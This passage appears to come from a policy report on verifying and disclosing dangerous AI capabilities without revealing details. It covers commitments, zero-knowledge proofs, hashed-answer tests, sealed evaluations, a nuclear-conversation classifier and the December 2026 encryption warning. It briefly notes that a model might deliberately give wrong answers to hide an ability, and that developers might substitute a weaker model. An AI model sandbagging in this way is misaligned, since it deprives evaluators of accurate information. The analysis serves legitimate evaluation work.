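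Panels should also choose some of the evidence themselves. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 test conversations, and ten contain a dangerous answer. If the developer selects 50 for the panel, all 50 may be harmless. If the panel picks 50 at random, it has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. With 250, the chance is about 94%. Random selection can't reveal tests that were never run or records that were deleted, so the panel also needs to test the model with its own questions. If a developer refuses any of this, the panel should be free to publish a list of the refusals, described in general terms.

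A panel reviewing the virologist's report would depend less on the developer, because she would bring the transcript herself. The panel would still need the developer's records to confirm that the conversation took place, and access to the model to check whether it repeats the correction. If her transcript and the records differ, the panel will know that one of them is wrong before it assesses the biology.

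## Proving a claim without revealing the method

A review panel can confirm the virologist's claim, but everyone outside the panel has to trust its members. Cryptographers have developed ways to support a claim that depend less on trusting people. These work well for warnings about software, where a computer can check whether a program crashes, but less well for biology, where a person has to judge whether advice to a laboratory is good.

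### Commitments

A commitment is a short published code that fixes a secret text now, so that its author can later prove what it said. The virologist takes her text *m* and a random number *r*, and publishes

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a code of fixed length and is practically impossible to reverse. She keeps *r* and *m* secret. Once the details are safe to release, she publishes both, and anyone can recompute *c* and compare.

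Suppose *m* is just her pathogen's number on a public list of 20, and that number is 7. A toy hash function squares its input, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. If she leaves out *r*, she publishes 7² = 49. An outsider can work out the codes for all 20 pathogens in a minute or two, and only number 7 gives 49. If she picks 583 as her random *r* and writes it in front of the message, written as 07, she gets 58307, which hashes to 57. For each of the 20 pathogens, at least two values of *r* would also give 57, so an outsider who doesn't know *r* learns nothing from the code.

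The toy function has a different weakness. An *r* of 234 and pathogen 12 also give 57, so she could later claim she had meant pathogen 12. Real hash functions prevent this because they have far more possible codes, at least 2<sup>224</sup> in the versions below, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same code. The random number is also much longer in practice, so nobody can try every value.

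A commitment proves that its author had the text by the time other people saw the code, but not that the text is true. Someone could commit to ten contradictory predictions and open only the one that came true, unless a public list shows all their commitments, including the unopened ones.

Anthropic has used commitments for software flaws its models found. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) included hashes of several reports and a promise to release each report within 135 days of telling the affected party. It acknowledged that the hashed files "could be empty".

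By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 commitments (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Each ledger entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers, and the project's name appears only when the disclosure period ends. In June, the security company VulnCheck wrote that the real test would come when 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline. By November the ledger included details of dozens of flaws, so Anthropic has opened at least some of its commitments.

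According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the contents stay secret, and outsiders can't tell whether the finding was a mistake. The dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. The list of what goes into each hash includes no random number, which probably matters little for a long technical report that nobody could guess word for word, but would matter a great deal for a message as short as "pathogen 7".

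The virologist could publish a cryptographic commitment to her full report on day 1. If the developer later denied that she had warned it about this correction, she could prove what she had written, but only once the correction was safe to release. Until then, the commitment would give nobody a reason to delay the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ without revealing which is red. Your friend hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped, and the two of you repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and your chance of being right every time would be about one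 in a million. Your friend ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) applied this idea to disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. An inspector wants to check that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't reveal the design. The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead by passing neutrons through both. The neutrons would normally leave a revealing picture in the detectors, so the owner first secretly loads the detectors with its negative. If the object matches the reference, the picture and the negative add up to a blank.

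A dishonest owner could prepare a special negative for a fake warhead. To catch this, the inspector randomly chooses which loaded detectors to use on which object, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the cheat. Glaser (2015) gives 95% confidence after five rounds.

The 2014 results were calculations, but *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the technique in a laboratory. The inspector learns only whether the two objects match, and still needs another reason to believe the reference is genuine. A later design, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, leaks slightly more, because inspectors could infer the combined mass and isotopes of the warhead and a filter that disguises it. Using one or two kilograms of weapons-grade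 plutonium in the filter makes that information useless, but is expensive.

Proofs about software use a different method. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a public program that adds two secret numbers. Someone can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If a public program has a flaw, someone can use an exploit as the secret input and prove that it makes the program misbehave without revealing the exploit.

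Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, did this for three flaws that were already public, using a computer with 128 processor cores:

| Program | Time to prove the flaw | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT (converts images) | Under 4 minutes | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg (processes video) | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (encrypts internet traffic) | Nearly 37 hours | 460 GB |

The proofs hid the exploits and the locations of the flaws, but each one revealed the program, the general type of flaw and an upper limit on how many steps the program takes to reach it. For OpenSSL, the proof also revealed which types of instruction were involved. Someone hunting for the flaw would therefore know which program to search and what type of flaw to look for.

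### Google's hidden circuits

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. In March 2026 Google estimated that this would take fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). The researchers withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations, because cryptocurrencies are very hard to patch. But they worried that an unsupported estimate could cause needless panic, so they published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that they had the circuits without revealing them.

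The proof covers the step of the attack that adds two points on the curve. It shows that the team has a circuit for this step with at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. The circuit gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. A hash function generated these inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not simply pick easy ones. The attack can tolerate a 1% error rate, and a circuit that failed on more than 1% of all inputs would have at most a 0.99<sup>9024</sup> chance of passing, or about 1 in 2<sup>130</sup>.

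Readers can use published methods to estimate how many gates the whole attack needs. The attack repeats the step 28 times, and each repetition needs about 0.2 million extra gates, which brings it to 2.9 million. The total is therefore about 81 million, within the 90 million that Google announced. The team acknowledged that the wording of the proof revealed two facts about the circuit's design, but both were common in earlier work.

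About two weeks later, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge a better result. His proof, valid under Google's original code, was for a circuit that supposedly used no Toffoli gates but actually used almost six million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Ryan's point was that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, though less in scientific experts and more in programming languages, proof systems and the people who build them.

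The secret lasted about two months before André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, published circuits with similar qubit and gate counts. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that the closest match uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. Gidney wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he was not surprised, because he had found Google's improvement and knew that an earlier Google paper had published the key technique.

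Gidney gives three general reasons why such secrets won't last. Announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem, knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find, and the announcement identifies people who could be forced to reveal it. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

Gidney's first two reasons are Bostrom's attention and idea hazards, and a convincing proof makes the idea hazard worse because it removes an attacker's doubt. Gidney may be too harsh in calling the benefits negligible, since defenders got a checkable estimate two months before anyone published a circuit. But two months is short compared with the years it takes to move to new cryptography. His third reason also applies to the virologist, who might prefer a clearinghouse to publish any proof for her.

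### Why most AI capabilities resist proof

In each of these cases, a machine can apply the test by checking whether the detectors show a blank or whether a program makes a memory error. There is no such test for the claim that a model gives useful help with a weapon. An expert has to judge whether the correction is right, how hard it would be to find elsewhere and how much it would help a plausible attacker.

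The virologist could try to prove a narrower claim, such as that a particular model wrote the text in her commitment. She would need the developer's cooperation, and the computation would be enormous. The OpenSSL proof took nearly 37 hours for 1.3 million program steps, while a large model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes. Newer proof systems are much faster, and Google's proof covered billions of processor cycles. But even a fast proof would show only that the model wrote the text, so readers would still not know whether the correction worked.

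She could also have a second AI model grade the answer and prove that this model rated it as dangerous. This turns the judgement into a computation, but readers have to trust the grader, which may be wrong about an unpublished laboratory method.

Hacking abilities are the main exception, because a machine can check whether an exploit works. But the proof shows only that somebody has an exploit, not whether an AI model found it or how much help the model had. People deciding whether to release the model care a great deal about both, though a software company may not care who found the flaw.

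### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers. Several experts write questions, hash the correct answers, and send the questions and hashes to an organiser. Each expert then answers the others' questions, also in hashed form. The organiser drops questions with too few answers or any disagreement, and publishes the rest with their hashes. A developer can hash its model's answers and count the matches. The organiser never sees a readable answer, so it has no answer key that somebody could steal.

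The answers have to be exact, because a difference of one letter produces a completely different hash. They also have to be hard to guess, because if the question is yes-or-no, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Hashing each answer together with its question stops attackers from preparing a single table of hashes that works for every test, but it doesn't hide the answer as a secret *r* would, because the question is public.

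Bricman therefore suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would take about a week. But an attacker could ask an AI model for its 100 most likely answers and try those in under two hours. Bricman recognises this problem and hopes the computing time needed will make other routes more attractive.

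The problem is serious because a novice with several plausible corrections could use the published hash to find the right one. Hashing answers is therefore safest when each answer is of little use on its own and the total score matters. The virologist's correction is a bad candidate because it is useful on its own and probably takes more than a word or two to explain. The method also can't show whether a model is deliberately giving wrong answers.

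### Stand-in tasks and supervised demonstrations

A tester can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous skill on a harmless task. Carlini and colleagues used already patched software flaws to stand in for ones they could not yet discuss. In one test, Anthropic's models tried to turn patched flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Readers could see how much better the new model was without learning about any unpatched flaw.

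Stand-ins from the past can be too easy, because the model may have seen the solution in training. When the team tested Mythos Preview on some known Linux flaws, it occasionally referred to published instructions for exploiting them. The virologist could avoid this by choosing an unpublished problem with a harmless virus. It would have to be different enough from the dangerous problem that its solution wouldn't risk revealing the correction, but similar enough that the developer couldn't reasonably say that success on one proves little about the other. Somebody who knows both problems would have to vouch for the comparison.

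The other option is to show the model's actual answers to an examiner who keeps no record. For instance, a second virologist could sit with the first at the developer's terminal, watch her question the model, and ask a few questions of her own. The examiner would sign only a short statement that the help was correct and beyond what a textbook offers. This works like a small review panel, without creating another copy of the transcript. The examiner will still remember the correction, so the two sides must choose someone they both trust with it.

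The developer could cheat by providing a weaker model for the demonstration. To discourage this, it could publish a commitment to the exact version before the demonstration and let an auditor check later that it released the same version. A changed version would need a new test, but the change would not prove bad faith, because the developer might have added safeguards.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude in a top-secret environment since April 2024. NNSA experts could recognise dangerous answers that Anthropic's staff had no clearance to judge.

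*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a version with no human examiner. The developer's model and the evaluator's questions go into a computing environment that neither side can look into. Only overall scores come out, and then the environment shuts down for good. Neither side gets the other's material, so the developer can't train a future model on the questions. This method suits tests that a computer can mark. To use it for the virologist's correction, someone would first have to write down what counts as a right answer, and anyone relying on the score would have to trust that marking scheme.

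### The nuclear classifier

NNSA's work with Anthropic also led to a safeguard, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and concerning ones. The agency knows which nuclear information is dangerous but can't fully explain this to a private company without revealing secrets, so it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build the classifier. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 21 August 2025) reported on the classifier.

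FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, to protect its users' privacy. NNSA then checked the classifier's judgments, which were 96% accurate, or about 12 mistakes in 300 prompts.

The overall figure doesn't show how many of those mistakes were missed threats and how many were false alarms. In real use, almost all nuclear questions come from students, engineers and other harmless people. If 100 conversations in a million were concerning, and the classifier misclassified 4% of both the concerning and the harmless ones, it would catch 96 of the 100 and flag about 40,000 harmless ones. Anthropic reported that early data from real conversations suggested the classifier worked well, and planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Separate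 rates for missed threats and false alarms would let outsiders judge how well it works.

The virologist could also tell the developer the stage of laboratory work at which the model's help becomes dangerous. The developer could then block detailed advice about that stage without reading the correction, though this would also block many honest researchers. They would have to keep the warning secret, because it would show an attacker which stage mattered.

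### Which layers each method can support

These methods support different layers of a capability report, and each one leaves something for the reader to trust.

| Layer | Methods that can support it | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | A supervised demonstration, or a zero-knowledge proof for some hacking abilities | The examiner's judgement, or that the model found the exploit itself |
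| Domain and severity | A stand-in task or a supervised demonstration | That the harmless task is a fair comparison, or the examiner's judgement |
| Test scores | Hashed answers or a sealed computing environment | That the questions are good and the model wasn't hiding its ability |
| Elicitation methods | A commitment, opened after the developer has blocked them | Everything, until the author opens it |
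| The model's outputs | A commitment, with warning signs for building a filter | That the outputs are correct |
| Access to the model | A commitment to the exact version, or a sealed computing environment | That the developer provided the right model |

The virologist can make her commitment in a few minutes, and a supervised demonstration might take a day if the developer agrees. Writing a good hashed test or finding a fair stand-in would probably take longer than her three weeks, so developers and evaluators should prepare those in advance.

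## Warning the public without the details

Specialists can check a proof or watch a supervised demonstration, but most people who need a warning have to rely on someone they trust to tell them how serious the danger is and what to do. In December 2026, the US government and two AI companies tried to warn people about weak encryption without saying which kinds were weak.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

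Since the summer, AI companies had been privately telling US officials at CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The NSA protects the government's secret communications and also breaks other countries' codes. Anthropic and OpenAI each found actual weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the government about them too.

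The findings stayed secret for months, but in late November rumours spread that AI models were close to settling P versus NP, a 55-year-old question about whether a computer can quickly find any answer that it can quickly check. Much of modern encryption depends on the answer being no. Other rumours claimed that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, which protects much of the web. On 30 November Anthropic published its lattice results, which were unrelated to the secret findings.

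On 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the AI companies' discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the faster move.

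According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged over the following days, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. A US official told Axios that "people don't need to hoard food."

### What the public learned

By then people knew the source of the warning, the broad area and the remedy. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, and the government's new post-quantum standards did not have them.

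People did not know which systems were weak, how an attack would work or exactly when the companies had found the flaws. They also had no estimate of the computing power an attack would need, although cryptographers had been able to publish such an estimate for the lattice results. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a 3 December statement from NIST, the federal standards institute, left open whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

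The companies had good reason to withhold the method, but a weaker case for withholding the dates. A rival might use the dates to work out which generation of models could find the flaws, but the public needs them to judge whether the government warned it promptly. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Anthropic made its discovery in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If so, the warning came one to two months after the first discovery, which seems reasonable for a flaw that nobody can patch quickly.

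### Whether people could act on the warning

Operators of national security systems got the clearest instructions. The NSA told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). For systems that could not yet move to the new standards, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. It also urged operators to build systems that can switch algorithms easily, ahead of a 1 January deadline, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Being able to switch easily is useful whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

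Ordinary businesses had less information. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts told them to adopt the new algorithms quickly, even though there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026), a blog post by an IT professional, began its advice with "Take a deep breath." NIST told organisations to start with high-risk and critical systems and promised a faster timetable soon, but until it arrived businesses did not know how quickly they had to act.

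Bitcoin owners were worse off because the companies did not answer their main question, which was whether the findings affected the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin's signatures rely on. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% on 5 December and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, but cryptocurrency prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of how owners reacted.

The companies' plans for their own systems were more informative than their reassurances. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. An executive order from June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. A company that knows the details and pays for a rushed migration probably regards the danger as real. Other organisations can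 use these plans as a guide, although AI companies have unusually valuable secrets to protect.

### What the conflicting statements cost

The Rupture Brief says Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's "significant threat" with the joint statement. Both can be true, because the joint statement denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, and a serious threat could be slower or narrower.

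It also matters how long a secret has to last. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications to read later, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure afterwards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Suppose an agency needs three years to replace its encryption and has to keep its messages secret for ten. A message it sends just before the change must stay unreadable until year 13. An attack that becomes practical in year eight would expose messages the agency still needs to keep secret, even though it poses no immediate threat to anyone's bank account. One sentence explaining this in both documents would have removed most of the apparent contradiction.

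Without it, even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity, Caputo and colleagues reported. Some people also confused the secret findings with the lattice papers. This mistake could have done harm, because lattices underlie some of the new standards. A manager who thought AI had just broken those standards would have had a reason to delay the move the NSA wanted.

Panic can also do harm. Soghoian compares a panicked migration to fixing the Y2K computer bug without the years of planning and testing, and warns that it could take down important systems.

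The companies' statement of 5 December cleared up much of this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. It seems the statement could have been published just as safely on 2 December. But according to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, so the companies may not have had a text ready. In 2012 the WHO's advisers wanted time to explain the H5N1 work before the journals published it. Officials who fear a leak may not have that time, so they have good reason to write the public explanation as soon as they receive a report.

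### How rumour filled the gap

The agencies kept the method secret, but their warning told everyone that there was a secret to find. Soghoian collected some of the resulting guesses and hints:

- **Matthew Prince**, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.
- **Filippo Valsorda**, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers.
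- **Bruce Schneier**, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken.
- **Rob Joyce**, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories.

Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a system broken once an attack needs less work than the designers promised, even if it still needs far more than anyone can do. His source and VandeHei could therefore both be right, since VandeHei says the companies have not cracked encryption and only believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

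By 7 December, sources had told The New York Times that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. If they were right, the press named the affected family less than a week after the warning. The rumour about RSA seems to have been wrong, at least for its common 2,048-bit version.

Attackers can act on a guess like this more easily than defenders can. An attacker who suspects a weakness in one family of algorithms can start looking for it immediately and loses only time if the guess is wrong, while a company can't easily justify replacing its encryption because of a blog post. So once a credible leak has named the affected system, official silence offers less protection and holds defenders back more. Confirming the name would still help attackers by removing their doubts. Officials should decide before issuing the warning how they will respond if the name leaks.

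Valsorda's inference also shows how a remedy can reveal part of a secret. The NSA told operators to remove some old methods but allowed others as a stopgap, and anyone could compare the two groups. The comparison proves little, because none of the methods to be removed had approval for national security systems. The agency could have revealed less by telling everyone to replace all the old methods at once, but that wouldn't have helped operators whose equipment can't run the new ones.

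The people best placed to correct false rumours had to stay quiet. Soghoian understands that experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. A spokesperson could deny the wildest claims, but denials also reveal information. If officials deny that RSA is affected and then refuse to discuss elliptic curves, people will infer that elliptic curves are affected. A safer approach is to announce at the start which systems are unaffected and then refuse to comment on any others, even those that are also unaffected.

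### The dispute over slowing the research

Weeks before the public warning, the NSA had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

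That fear is reasonable. Each improvement to an unpublished attack means a thief could steal a stronger one, while defenders need years to migrate regardless of the attackers' progress. A pause could let the defenders catch up.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues against slowing such research. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure, with time to fix deployed systems, but treats the pace of discovery as a separate question. Cryptography is strong, she argues, because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field as well as expertise.)

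Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement and announced no pause. They said they test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and to give defenders time by finding weaknesses early. But they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

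Those safeguards could hinder open scrutiny. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results used AI models to try to improve the attack, and a strict filter could block the next group that tries. The companies could give vetted cryptographers wider access, as some developers already do for biologists.

Much of the disagreement is over how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses within about a month of each other, which suggests the wait would be short. If so, a pause at those companies would gain little time and leave defenders knowing less about the danger. The evidence is weaker if OpenAI already had a rough idea of what Anthropic had found. The companies say their researchers worked separately, but the phrase "largely reproduced" leaves some doubt.

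The other part of the reported request, a small and well-guarded team, is a better idea because it would let the work continue with fewer people who could leak it. But the NSA is an awkward supervisor because it might want to use a flaw that everyone else needs to fix. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the agency had known about Heartbleed, a serious bug in a popular encryption library, for at least two years and had exploited it, which the NSA denied. Soghoian argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws favours secrecy, and that it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics at all. A team that also answered to NIST and to a few outside cryptographers would be easier to trust.

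### The elements of a usable warning

Someone who receives a warning needs to know how severe the danger is, who is affected, what to do, who has checked the claim and when to expect more information. The December warning covered some of these better than others.

| Element | On 2 December | Added by 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | A "significant threat", but not an "immediate and widespread" one | The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public |
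| **Who is affected** | Users of "some cryptography currently in use" | The companies said the post-quantum standards were unaffected; unnamed sources pointed to elliptic curves |
| **What to do** | Move to post-quantum cryptography, with detailed guidance for national security systems | NIST said to start with high-risk and critical systems |
| **Who has checked it** | The agencies, in consultation with the companies | A British official called the discovery valid |
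| **When to expect more** | Nothing specific | NIST promised a new timetable "soon" |

The instructions were the best part of the warning, because the agencies could give them without describing the flaw and most large organisations had at least heard of post-quantum cryptography.

Independent checking was much weaker, because at first everyone vouching for the claim had either made the discovery or worked for the US government. The most useful later confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He also said that it posed no immediate threat. A second government's opinion has some value, but Whitehouse published no reasoning that outsiders could examine.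 A zero-knowledge proof like Google's would have convinced more people, though it would have had to state which system the attack worked on. Naming two or three independent cryptographers who had seen the evidence would have been simpler.

The easiest problem to fix was that officials gave no date for their next announcement. If people know that officials will speak again in two weeks, even just to say that nothing has changed, they have less reason to treat each silence as a clue. A fixed schedule also lets people recognize an unplanned announcement as significant.

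All five elements would have fitted in one short message on 2 December:

> Two AI companies have found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The public faces no immediate threat, but adversaries may later be able to read secrets they intercept today. The new post-quantum standards are unaffected. Organisations should move to them, starting with systems that protect secrets for many years. British experts have examined the findings and consider them valid. We will publish a timetable by 16 December.

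The last two sentences would have required the British agency's agreement and a decision about the date, but no technical detail.

How well a warning works also depends on how often people hear one. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti calling such a message from the NSA "quite rare". Its rarity probably helped it get attention. But Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, reports that Prince expects the December scare to be only the start. If officials issue a vague warning every few months and nothing visible follows, people will start to ignore them. The warnings would stay effective longer if officials stated the severity in the same terms each time and announced when a danger had passed.

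### Why a biological warning is harder

Governments and companies were already replacing their old encryption because of quantum computers before anyone announced the new weaknesses, so telling them to do it faster revealed little about those weaknesses. Messages that an adversary has already recorded stay vulnerable, but the new encryption protects everything sent after the switch.

Officials can't replace a population's immune system the way a company replaces software, and biological countermeasures are often specific to one threat. A government that suddenly orders a large stock of one antitoxin reveals which toxin it fears. More general measures, such as better screening of DNA orders or cleaner indoor air, don't reveal a specific pathogen, but they may protect people less well and take years to become widespread.

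While the model is unreleased, the virologist can propose delaying the release as a general remedy. If she goes to a journalist on day 14, she could say that a second virologist has confirmed her warning and that the developer should wait for an independent review. She could also say that the public needs to do nothing for now and that she will give an update before the planned release date. None of this identifies the pathogen or the laboratory step.

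If the model is already public, she has no such remedy to offer, and ordinary people can do nothing with the news. An attacker can act on it at once. The developer can add a filter, so she would do better to warn the developer and health officials first, and to speak publicly once the filter works or it is clear that the developer won't build one.
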